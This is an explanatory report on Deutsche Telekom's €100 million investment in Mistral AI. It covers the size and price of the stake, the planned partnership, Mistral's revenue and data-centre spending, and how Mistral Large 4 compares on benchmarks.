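# Deutsche Telekom's stake in Mistral AI

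## What did Deutsche Telekom and Mistral AI announce?

On 19 November 2026 Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, confirmed that it had invested €100 million in the French company Mistral AI. Mistral builds large language models, AI systems that write text and program code on request. *Der Spiegel* first reported the investment, and Telekom confirmed it when asked, according to *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI*, a dpa news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Telekom invested through its T.Capital Tech Fund, which it uses to invest in technology companies. It called the purchase a first step towards a strategic partnership in which the two companies would help German businesses and public bodies adopt AI.

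The fund bought its shares in Mistral's Series D, according to Telecompaper's *Deutsche Telekom's T.Capital invests EUR 100 million in Mistral AI*. A Series D is the fourth of the main funding rounds in which a young, unlisted company raises money by issuing new shares. The company agrees a price with one or more lead investors, and others then buy in, usually on the same terms. The money normally goes to the company, not to its earlier shareholders. Mistral's round raised €3 billion in September 2026, led by the South Korean electronics company Samsung, and valued the whole company at more than €21 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). At that price, €100 million buys a little under 0.5% of Mistral.

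Tech.eu's September list of more than twenty investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, the asset manager BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, but not Telekom. *Deutsche Telekom Puts €100 Million Into Mistral* (Faisal, 2026) counts the €100 million as part of the original €3 billion and notes that the round has not grown since. If that is right, the fund either bought its stake in September without publicity or took up part of the round later. Telekom gave no date for the purchase in the statements that news agencies carried.

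### The two companies

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta. The company presents itself as a European alternative to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It began with models and now also sells developer tools, business applications and computing capacity, according to Faisal. Its newer products include Studio, a platform on which a customer's staff can build AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps, using other software) and run them in a public cloud, a private cloud or their own data centre. Mistral released a public preview of Studio on 5 November, two weeks before the Telekom news.

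Mistral says it is active in 20 countries and supports more than 125 large customers in AI projects that are critical to their business. Ostfriesen-Zeitung names Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip production machines, as customers. ASML also invested about €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder, so Mistral already had a customer as an investor. It is unclear from the customer count how much each customer spends or how many have moved past a trial.

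Telekom is a much larger company than Mistral. It grew out of the West German post office's telephone monopoly and is based in Bonn. Its revenue in 2024 was about €116 billion, well over half of it from T-Mobile US, the American mobile operator it controls. The German state is Telekom's largest shareholder and also one of the customers that Telekom and Mistral hope to win. It holds somewhat more than a quarter of the shares, partly directly and partly through KfW, the state development bank, and the rest trade on the stock exchange.

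Telekom's T.Capital Tech Fund supplied the money. Telekom has described it as a €2 billion technology fund, which makes the Mistral purchase about a twentieth of its size. T-Systems, Telekom's IT services subsidiary, sells cloud, AI and integration work to companies and public bodies, and would be the natural unit to run any joint business. Its chief executive, Ferri Abolhassan, also sits on Telekom's management board and spoke for Telekom on 19 November.

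The two companies had a commercial tie before the stake became public. In September Deutsche Telekom (2026) announced Voice AI Notes, a service that records, transcribes and summarises mobile calls for small and medium-sized businesses, on tariffs available from 5 October. A Mistral model, Mistral Small 4, analyses the transcript and picks out the agreed tasks and appointments. Telekom runs the service in its own cloud, processes the data in European data centres, and deletes the recording and transcript after sending the summary.

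### Open-weight models, closed models and sovereign AI

Much of Mistral's appeal to a company like Telekom comes from how it distributes its models. A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed during training and determine how the model responds to text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model under the terms of a licence. Users can then keep their prompts and documents on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter their copy of the model. However, users must provide their own hardware, staff and security measures. Open-weight models are also often not fully open, because many developers don't release the training data.

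The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers send text to a service that the developer runs or has authorised, and get the answer back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. This spares customers a lot of work, but the developer sets the price, decides on changes to the model and chooses when to retire it. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, though not of everything it sells. Faisal's example is a trillion-parameter model, nicknamed "Le Chonk", which Mistral released in October.

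A company that lets others download its models has to earn money from licences, hosting, software and help with installation, so a partner with a large sales force and its own data centres is valuable to Mistral. Where the licence allows it, Telekom can host Mistral's open-weight models without owning shares in the company, though the shares might bring closer cooperation or a financial return.

Both companies rely on the phrase "sovereign AI", which broadly refers to AI whose data, models, computers and operation stay under the control of the user or the user's country. Mistral's version centres on the user rather than the country. FinTech Global's *Mistral raises €3bn to make sovereign AI the frontier* lists its four elements: data that stay within the organisation, models that the organisation can control and adapt, private computing capacity with predictable supply, and finished systems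 that the organisation can fully control and audit. None of these is specific to Europe, so a manufacturer in Ohio could meet all four.

Telekom describes Voice AI Notes as a sovereign European environment because the model is French, the cloud is Telekom's own and the data centres are in Europe. The customer controls little of this directly and relies on Telekom. Not every component is European, since the software that connects the mobile network to the AI comes from AudioCodes, an Israeli company. This arrangement is probably sensible for a dentist's practice or a plumbing firm, but a defence ministry also buying a "sovereign" service might want something much closer to Mistral's four elements.

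### What the partnership is for

Deutsche Telekom and Mistral AI plan to help businesses and public institutions in Germany introduce AI that fits their needs, above all in industry and regulated sectors, according to trend.at's *Deutsche Telekom steigt bei KI-Startup Mistral ein* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. In fields such as banking, health care and public administration, the law restricts how organisations can use their data and how much work they can outsource, so an AI service that sends confidential records abroad can be hard to approve, however good the model is.

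Telecompaper reports that Telekom would contribute its infrastructure, customer relationships and integration experience, while Mistral would contribute models, business software and applications. In practice, some of their work would overlap. If a machine builder wanted its technicians to be able to ask questions about forty years of maintenance records, someone would have to choose a model, perhaps train it further on the firm's documents, connect it to the databases, restrict each employee's access to permitted records, and keep the system running. Mistral is strongest in the early steps and Telekom in the later ones. Both can do the steps in between, since Telekom's T-Systems sells integration services, and Mistral sells deployment tools and already works directly with large customers.

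In explaining the deal, Abolhassan said that Europe's competitiveness depends on whether it can develop and use powerful AI, and that companies must be able to trust the technology while keeping control of their data. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, said that the founders had set up the company so that European firms could use capable AI under their full control, with their own data and on their own infrastructure. He added that Telekom and Mistral could together bring such AI to German industry and public institutions on a large scale. Libre Mercado's *Deutsche Telekom entra en la 'startup' de IA Mistral* (2026) attributes Bergqvist's remarks to Abolhassan, almost certainly by mistake, because the speaker explains why "we" created Mistral.

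These are arguments for working together, which the companies could do equally well under a supply contract, without Telekom buying shares. Libre Mercado also quotes Maneesh Sharma, a partner at the fund, who made the case for buying shares. Sharma said that Mistral could become a world leader in AI for businesses, and that the €100 million reflects confidence in its team, technology and market. He added last that the investment would also create opportunities for joint business with Telekom. On this account, the purchase is an ordinary venture investment made with some hope of joint business.

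The companies also pointed to their existing operations in Germany. Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February and said in the week before the announcement that it would expand the centre. Mistral recently opened an office in the same city, which the companies cited as a sign of its growing presence in the country. APA's report doesn't give the office's opening date or staff numbers, so its size and role are unclear.

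### What is done, what is planned and what is missing

The investment is the only part of the announcement that is complete, and the companies have published nothing that ties the money to Germany. The Series D will pay for research, infrastructure and international growth, according to Lepke, Braun and colleagues, writing for EQT, the investment firm that manages one of the round's co-lead investors. Telekom's €100 million is a thirtieth of the round.

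Telekom and Mistral plan to work jointly with customers, but the announcement is cautiously worded. Telecompaper's summary describes the investment as "an initial step toward a future strategic partnership". Telekom used firmer language when the same fund invested in Quantum Systems, a maker of surveillance drones. In *Deutsche Telekom strengthens its commitment to the defense sector*, Leigers wrote for Telekom that the company was forming a strategic partnership to protect critical infrastructure. The weaker wording for Mistral suggests that the two companies had not signed a comparable agreement by 19 November.

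The companies gave no timetable and named no joint product or customer. They did not explain how they would share revenue, or which of them would sign the contract with a client and be responsible when a system fails. Telekom has been more specific about other deals when it had details to report. *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom launch collaboration to deliver powerful new AI products*, written by Fulde for the company, described a multi-year collaboration with first pilots in the first quarter of 2026. When T-Systems won a contract to supply computing capacity for SOOFI, a project to build an open European language model, TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Deutsche Telekom, Iliad, Orange & Ericsson* named the customer as Leibniz University Hannover and put the contract's value in the tens of millions of euros.

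Those two deals also bear on whether the arrangement is exclusive, which Telekom and Mistral did not say. Telekom already works with one of Mistral's main American competitors and rents computers to a project that may one day produce a rival European model. In July, Mistral agreed to extend its alliance with Microsoft in a deal worth several billion euros, also aimed at sensitive companies and public authorities. An exclusive arrangement would conflict with commitments on both sides, so each probably remains free to work with others.

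On 27 November, eight days after the news broke, Faisal still had no timetable or named deployment to report. In the same article, he nonetheless describes Telekom as Mistral's distributor and the arrangement as the strongest distribution deal Mistral has signed. That goes too far, because a distribution deal obliges someone to sell something, and neither company has announced such an obligation.

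## How much of Mistral did Telekom buy, and is the price justified?

Telekom's fund bought slightly under 0.5% of Mistral, assuming it paid the same price as the other investors in September 2026. That price valued Mistral at about 24 times the annual revenue it expected to reach by the end of the year. OpenAI's valuation at the time was about 17 times its revenue, so Telekom paid more per euro of sales for a far smaller company. Mistral's growth makes the price defensible. The main worry is how much Mistral will have to spend on data centres to keep growing, and how many new shares it will have to sell to pay for them.

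### The size of the stake

Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion for the Series D, which includes the €3 billion raised in the round. The pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money arrived, was therefore about €18 billion.

An investor's share is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation, because the investor's own money is by then part of what the company owns:

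€100 million ÷ €21,000 million = 0.476%

The stake is at most 0.476%, because Mistral put its valuation at "more than" €21 billion. At €21.5 billion, the stake would be 0.465%. Dividing by the pre-money figure would give 0.56%, which overstates the stake. The fund's money made up 3.3% of the round.

News reports of the deal don't mention a percentage, voting rights, a board seat or a veto. With less than half a percent of the shares, Telekom could not block anything by voting. Any influence small investors have in a start-up comes from the shareholders' agreement, which can entitle them to regular accounts, a seat at board meetings or a say over a sale of the company. Lead investors usually negotiate the stronger rights for themselves, so T.Capital probably didn't get much more than access to the accounts and perhaps an option to buy shares in later rounds.

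The stake also gives Telekom little financial reward for finding Mistral new customers. Suppose Telekom's sales staff brought Mistral an extra €50 million of revenue a year, and investors valued it at 24 times revenue, like the rest of Mistral's sales. Mistral would be worth €1.2 billion more, but Telekom's share of the gain would be less than €6 million. Nearly all of Telekom's profit from such contracts would have to come from its own fees for hosting and integration.

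### Did Telekom join in September or later?

The date matters because shares in AI companies fell sharply in between. Telekom was not on the list of 23 investors that Mistral published on 8 September.

Telekom's investment was not especially small for this round. In July, Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* cited a Financial Times report that Samsung might invest about €1 billion. If it did, the other 22 named investors put in an average of about €90 million each. An investor of €100 million would normally have been named too, which suggests that Telekom invested afterwards.

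However, Mistral's lists of investors may not be complete. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* reports that the American investment firm PSG Equity, which co-led the Series D, had been a shareholder since the Series C a year earlier. Yet Caisse des Dépôts, the French state's investment institution, did not name PSG among the Series C investors in its announcement at the time. PSG either invested without being publicly named or joined after the announcement, and Telekom could have done the same.

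The November press reports don't make clear which funding round the fund joined. *Deutsche Telekom steigt bei Mistral ein* (2026), an agency summary of the *Spiegel* story, says the fund took part in Mistral's "latest" round. The dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung says it invested in a "new" round and describes the September round separately, as if there were two. Telecompaper and Faisal both place the purchase in the Series D, which Faisal says closed in September.

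These accounts are consistent if the round had more than one closing. A company often signs with its main investors first, announces the total, and lets others buy at the same price over the following months. The later investments can be part of the announced total or added to it, but this barely changes the size of Telekom's stake. An extra €100 million would raise the post-money valuation to €21.1 billion and reduce the stake to 0.474%.

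A different price would change the size of the stake more. If Telekom had negotiated a post-money valuation of €17 billion in November, it would have bought 0.59%. Nothing in the coverage suggests such a discount, so the September price remains the best assumption.

### What later rounds would do to the stake

Mistral will probably issue more shares, and each new issue will dilute Telekom's stake, reducing its percentage of the company, unless Telekom buys some of them. Suppose Mistral later raises €4 billion at a post-money valuation of €40 billion. The new investors would own a tenth of the company, and everyone else would keep nine-tenths of their old percentage. Telekom's stake would fall from 0.476% to 0.43% but would be worth about €171 million, a gain of 71%.

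Telekom would have to buy 0.476% of the new shares in that round, for about €19 million, to keep its percentage stake. Investors often negotiate a right to do this, called a pro-rata right.

Dilution hurts existing investors when the share price falls. If Mistral instead had to raise €2 billion at a post-money valuation of €12 billion, Telekom's stake would shrink to 0.40% and its value would fall to about €48 million. Some investors protect themselves with an anti-dilution clause, which gives them extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid.

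A liquidation preference offers another kind of protection. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company closes or is sold, holders of these shares get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. In the most common version, each investor can either take back what it paid or convert its shares into ordinary ones and receive its percentage of the proceeds. Neither company has said whether Telekom's shares carry such a preference, but most shares sold in late venture rounds do.

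If Mistral sold for €10 billion, Telekom would get about €48 million for a 0.476% stake in ordinary shares, or its full €100 million back with the standard preference. In a €2 billion sale, ordinary shares would bring it less than €10 million. If Series D investors had a preference over all other shareholders, they would split the €2 billion, and Telekom's one-thirtieth share would be about €67 million. It would get less if earlier investors ranked equally with them, and Mistral's lenders would be paid before any shareholder.

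The preference has no value above €21 billion, because Telekom would do better by converting its preferred shares into ordinary ones. It would also normally disappear in a stock market listing, since preferred shares then become ordinary shares. If Mistral listed at €10 billion, Telekom would hold shares worth €48 million.

The same protection is a reason to be careful with the headline valuation of €21 billion. That figure is the price of a Series D share multiplied by the total number of Mistral shares. The total includes the ordinary shares of founders and employees, which have no preference, so a careful buyer would pay less for them.

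Telekom may have to wait a long time before it can sell its stake. Mistral's finance chief, Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that a listing was always an option, but that its timing was "still up in the air" and Mistral was not discussing one (*French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

### Earlier rounds and ASML's stake

Mistral has raised money about once a year, at a much higher valuation each time. Sacra's *Mistral* lists a €105 million seed round in June 2023 and a €385 million Series A that December, led by the American venture capital firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Andreessen Horowitz respectively. A Series B in June 2024 raised another €600 million, partly as debt, and valued Mistral at about €5.8 billion.

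ASML led the Series C in September 2025, supplying about €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised, at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. A year later, Samsung led the Series D with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. According to TNW, the European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, and in May 2026 it chose EQT to run the fund.

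Much of the coverage noted that Mistral's valuation had nearly doubled in a year. Existing shareholders gained less than that, because €3 billion of the new figure was the new investors' cash. The valuation rose about 54%, from €11.7 billion after the Series C to €18 billion before the Series D. The price of each share rose by less if Mistral issued other shares in between, for example to its staff.

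ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral. The Series D would have cut this to about 9.5%, but ASML also took part in that round and may have bought enough to keep its share from falling. Either way, it owns at least 20 times as much as Telekom. If Samsung invested the €1 billion that the Financial Times expected, it holds almost 5%, ten times Telekom's share.

ASML's rights are better known than Telekom's. ASML said in 2025 that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's strategic committee, giving ASML an advisory role. The two companies also agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's machines, research and operations. Telekom has not announced a seat, and it describes its partnership with Mistral as a future one.

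Even ASML, which holds 11% of Mistral, can advise the company but not control it. The announcement published by Caisse des Dépôts stressed that the round reaffirmed Mistral's independence. Since ASML got only an advisory seat, Mistral is unlikely to have given a veto to an investor with 0.5%.

### Revenue and targets

Mistral is a private company and releases its revenue figures piecemeal, mostly in interviews. The usual measure is annual recurring revenue, which is the current monthly income from subscriptions and continuing contracts multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than its revenue over the past year.

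Arthur Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year before, The Decoder reported. Mistral had already reported €300 million, or about $350 million, in September 2025, according to Maddyness. On these figures, revenue grew about seventeenfold in the first seven months and by perhaps 15 or 20% in the next five. The comparison may be unfair, since companies define recurring revenue differently and some include contracts that customers have not started paying for.

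Mistral's executives and the press have not always used the same currency or measure of revenue when giving the company's target for 2026. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft in September that annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by December. VentureBeat reported in May that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue for 2026, and Mistral gave a similar target in evidence to the French parliament, published by the Assemblée nationale.

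Those are very different goals. If Mistral's annualised revenue rose steadily from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, the company would take in a little over $600 million during the year. To earn €1 billion within 2026, it would have needed to grow far faster. The calculations below use Bergqvist's version, which is more recent and more plausible.

Mistral told parliament that it made about 30% of its sales in France and 75% in Europe overall. Germany is part of the remaining European share of about 45%, so Telekom has room to increase sales there noticeably. In January, Mistral's income came from licensing models to businesses and from business and consumer subscriptions to its chat assistant, according to Maddyness. Mistral's executives did not give a profit or loss with these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company spends to earn a euro of revenue.

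### How the price compares

At the exchange rate Landauro and Howcroft used, €21 billion was about $24.4 billion. The ratio of price to revenue depends heavily on which month's revenue is used. February's figure gives a ratio of about 61, but this compares a September price with older sales. If revenue had grown steadily towards the target, it would have reached an annualised rate of roughly $750 million when the round was announced. This is an estimate, because Mistral has not published a figure for September.

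| Company and valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Series C, €11.7 billion | €300 million (September 2025) | 39 |
| Mistral, Series D, $24.4 billion | about $750 million (estimate, September 2026) | about 33 |
| Mistral, Series D, $24.4 billion | $1 billion (target, December 2026) | 24 |
| OpenAI, $852 billion | about $50 billion (autumn 2026) | 17 |

On these figures, the Series D investors paid somewhat less per euro of revenue than ASML had paid a year earlier, because Mistral's revenue had grown faster than its valuation.

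They still paid more, relative to revenue, than OpenAI's valuation would imply. Landauro and Howcroft gave that valuation as $852 billion in September, and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is a ratio of about 17, but OpenAI's investors had agreed on their price earlier in the year, when its sales were lower, so they accepted a higher ratio.

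The comparison also depends on how each company counts sales through partners. A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI circulated in September, and Axios later reported that it counted these sales in full, as Anthropic does. With that figure, OpenAI's ratio would be 12. Mistral also sells through partners but has not explained how it counts those sales.

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in September, nearly 40 times Mistral's valuation. It went public on 19 November, the day the Telekom investment became known, and press reports of its value that day range from $1.3 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, gave $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at the issue price of $83. At the closing price of $97.17, those shares were worth about $1.75 trillion, the figure in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest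 IPO ever* (2026).

The valuation in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) must be based on fewer shares, probably excluding those that employees and others can still claim. Valuations of private companies usually include such shares, so $1.75 trillion is the better figure to compare with Mistral's €21 billion.

At that value, Anthropic would have the same ratio as Mistral, 24, if its annualised revenue were about $72 billion. If its revenue was higher, its shares were cheaper than Mistral's by this measure. At September's value of $965 billion, the revenue needed to match Mistral's ratio was about $40 billion.

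This kind of ratio doesn't account for growth or costs. A company with $1 billion of revenue can double it more easily than one with $50 billion. Mistral now sells software licences, which bring in money year after year at little extra expense, but it also rents out computers, which it has to keep buying.

### Data centres and debt

In January Mistral had earmarked €1 billion for capital spending, according to Maddyness. In February it announced €1.2 billion for data centres in Sweden. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that by September the company was spending €4 billion on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, with one site running outside Paris and the Swedish one under construction. The €4 billion is more than the whole Series D and over four times the revenue target, though Mealha doesn't say how many years this spending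 covers.

Mistral borrowed part of the money. In March seven banks lent it $830 million, about €710 million, for the site outside Paris. The loan pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to Neuronfeed, an online aggregator. That is about $60,000 of debt per chip, though some of the money may go on servers, cabling and cooling. Borrowing spares Telekom and the other shareholders some dilution, but Mistral must pay the banks whether or not customers use the chips, which lose value quickly as better ones come out.

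Mistral has tried to limit this risk by finding customers early. TNW reports that Mistral sold capacity to European industrial groups before the data centre existed. Microsoft did not take part in the Series D, but under the July deal it will also pay for some of Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. If such contracts run for several years, they make the debt much safer.

Mensch said in September that Mistral would rent computing capacity to others and planned eventually to rely entirely on capacity it had built itself. He added that the computing power it owned would "grow around 100%" in five years. He probably meant that the owned share of its computing would rise to nearly 100%, since only doubling its own computing power in that time would be slow for a company that wants to train bigger models.

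Either way, the building will probably cost more than Mistral has. The Series D and the bank loan total about €3.7 billion, and the Series D also has to pay for research and expansion abroad. Unless sales grow very quickly or lenders provide much more, Mistral will have to sell more shares, and Telekom will regularly face the dilution described above.

Mistral has not said how much of its $1 billion revenue target would come from renting out computers. Rental income carries heavy costs for equipment and electricity, so if it makes up a large part of the target, a price of 24 times revenue is steeper than it looks.

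### Is €21 billion too much?

To earn 20% a year for five years, a fairly ordinary aim for a risky investment, Telekom would need the share price to rise to about two and a half times what it paid. That would value the existing shares at some €52 billion. By then Mistral would be growing more slowly, and investors might pay ten times revenue rather than 24. At that multiple, Mistral would need roughly €5.2 billion of annual revenue, six times the target for the end of 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 43% a year, and somewhat more to allow for dilution.

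This growth rate is demanding, but Mistral has recently grown much faster. If its revenue grew only 25% a year, it would reach about €2.6 billion. On the same assumptions, Telekom's stake would then be worth around €125 million before dilution, a return of less than 5% a year.

There are good reasons to expect the faster growth. Only about 13.5% of businesses in the EU use AI, according to Mealha, so most of Mistral's home market is still untapped. Many of the customers it wants also care where their data go and who could cut off their service, and they have few European suppliers to choose from. Even Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, which judged that American competitors had clearly pulled ahead of Mistral's models, said the company might still find a market of its own.

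PSG Equity's decision to help lead a round at a much higher valuation is also evidence that the price is justified. PSG already owned shares, so it had probably seen more of Mistral's accounts than an outsider could. As a financial investor, it has no chips or phone contracts to sell.

Some investors in the round have reasons to invest beyond the return on their shares. Samsung makes memory chips and Nvidia makes processors, so both gain if Mistral builds more data centres. The Scaleup Europe Fund has a public purpose as well as a financial one. Investors like these can accept a price that would be too high for a purely financial investor, and so can Telekom, if it expects enough business from the partnership. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence that Mistral is worth €21 billion than a purely financial investor's would be.

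The strongest reason for doubt is that Mistral may have to match its American rivals' spending with much less revenue. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, published in August, says Mistral has fallen behind because it lacks computing power and funding, though its sales are growing. The Series D helps with both shortages, but €3 billion is small beside the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing. Mistral's customers may also stop paying for independence if the gap in quality becomes too wide.

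Telekom can afford to lose the entire €100 million, which is less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, although Faisal describes the purchase as one of the largest single bets by its fund.

Technology shares have fallen since Mistral and its investors agreed on the price. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November, closing about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. calculated. Investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off, and both worries apply to Mistral. Mistral's shares don't trade, so they have no daily market price. Telekom's €100 million stake would be worth about €88 million if they had fallen as far as the Nasdaq, or €75 million if they had fallen as far as the chip makers.

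Those figures may overstate the loss. The Nasdaq reached its record after Mistral announced its round, so some of the later fall only reversed gains since then. Investors were also still eager for some AI developers. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day despite the wider sell-off, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). But Anthropic is one of the leaders in the field, and that enthusiasm may not extend to a company trying to catch up. T.Capital paid the going rate if it signed in September, but probably paid a little too much if it signed in November at the September price.

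## How good are Mistral's models?

Mistral's best model, Mistral Large 4, can handle a lot of routine business work but is far behind the best models of late 2026. In October it scored 26 points on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The best closed models scored almost 60, and the best open-weight models then available for download, both Chinese, scored 32. Large 4 was the strongest open-weight model from outside China at the time, but Amazon's Ergo has probably overtaken it since. Telekom would need Mistral's permission to sell access to Large 4, because its licence is stricter than its predecessor's.

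### What Mistral Large 4 is

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its online service on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. The model reads text and images and writes text. It can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, very roughly 2,000 pages. Mistral trained it on data in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that training took about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral's announcement gives 3,800, so the higher number is probably rounded. Running 3,800 chips for 60 days is about 5.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that would cost about $22 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

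After the preview, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral says this raised the model's score on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 28% to 41% and cut the amount of text it wrote while working by 30%. Such a large gain in three weeks suggests that the model still had room to improve.

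### Why only part of the model works at a time

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion (4.7%) for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the model contains 128 smaller networks called "experts". For each token, a component called a router picks the four most suitable experts, and one further expert processes every token. The model combines their results and passes them to its next layer, where the router chooses again.

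The word "expert" is a little misleading, because there is no law expert or chemistry expert. The router learns during training how to choose experts for each token, and it often divides the work in ways that match no human subject. Heise's *Mistral 3*, which covers the previous model, gives the misleading impression when it describes the relevant expert in a field answering the question.

Some reports give 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion because the higher figure includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end.

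This design makes the model much cheaper to run. A model does roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token, so Large 4 needs about 100 billion calculations, compared with about 2.1 trillion if it used all its parameters. The cost falls by less than this twentyfold difference because the chips also spend time moving data between one another.

Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it has to keep all of them in memory. The next token might need any of the experts, and a server with many users will need nearly all of them at any moment. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,050 gigabytes. Mistral also released a compressed version that stores most parameters in about half a byte each. It runs on four of Nvidia's large data-centre chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc,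 2026). That is still far more hardware than an ordinary office server has, so most firms that want Large 4 will need someone to host it.

### How it scores overall, and what it costs

Artificial Analysis (2026) weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally in its Intelligence Index. The office tasks include producing documents, operating business software and answering questions about long PDF files. The general knowledge part includes 3,000 factual questions, with a separate score for how often the model avoids making up an answer. For 60% of the index, the test questions or their answers are private, so developers cannot easily train their models on them.

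Large 4 scored 26 points, ranking tenth of the 23 models in one comparison that Maier cites. The table compares it with some of the others by score and average fee per task on the index, using figures that KIberblick and Artificial Analysis published in late October.

| Model | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort | closed | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 57 | $6.24 |
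| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | closed | 35 | $0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 32 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 32 | $5.01 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open-weight | 26 | $2.06 |

Large 4 costs much less than the most expensive models, but some cheaper models score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored more than twice as high for about 60% of the cost. Even at its lowest thinking setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Large 4 at half the cost. A customer choosing on quality and price alone would have little reason to pick Large 4.

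The cost per task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest weakness at the preview, when the list price was about twice as high. These fees matter less to a company that runs the model on its own machines, since its costs depend mainly on how busy it keeps those machines.

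The index leaves out two things that Mistral emphasises. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as mainly an English text test, so it is a poor guide to how well Large 4 writes German or reads a technical drawing. Large 4 may do relatively better on a German insurer's letters than its score suggests, but so may its rivals. Large 4 is also fast, with a measured speed of 161 tokens per second reported by KIberblick, which only two of the models in that comparison beat.

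### Why coding scores differ so much

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and first cites its 41% score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test gives a model 66 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, and checks automatically whether each attempt passes. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40% in Mistral's chart. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, for 198 attempts in all, so a one-point lead is about two attempts. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily produce that lead.

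Artificial Analysis reportedly measured only 25% for Large 4 on the same test in its own setup. A language model only produces text, so to do a task on a computer it needs software called a harness, which gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and ends the attempt when time or money runs out. Mistral's chart attributes the 41% to Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding agents. The 25% may come from the separate runs for the Intelligence Index, in which case both figures could be correct.

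A 16-point gap is large but not implausible. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested one model, Kimi K3, in twelve harness configurations, and the pass rate ranged from 50% to 66.7%. Each configuration was tested on only 30 tasks, so the best solved five more than the worst. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found differences of at most 8 points for two other models in three harnesses, but tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

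A model doesn't always do better in its own developer's harness. In Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% of the same tasks in a neutral one. Anthropic's harness did worse on changes to existing software and much better on contest puzzles, though Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results. This is a reason for customers to test a model in the software their staff will use.

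The setup also affects Mistral's claim to lead on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the people in charge of a software project would accept a model's changes. Mistral's chart shows Large 4 at 19.7% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%, but Artificial Analysis got 28% for DeepSeek in its own run. Large 4 leads only if it would gain as much from the same setup. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% there, so both are far behind.

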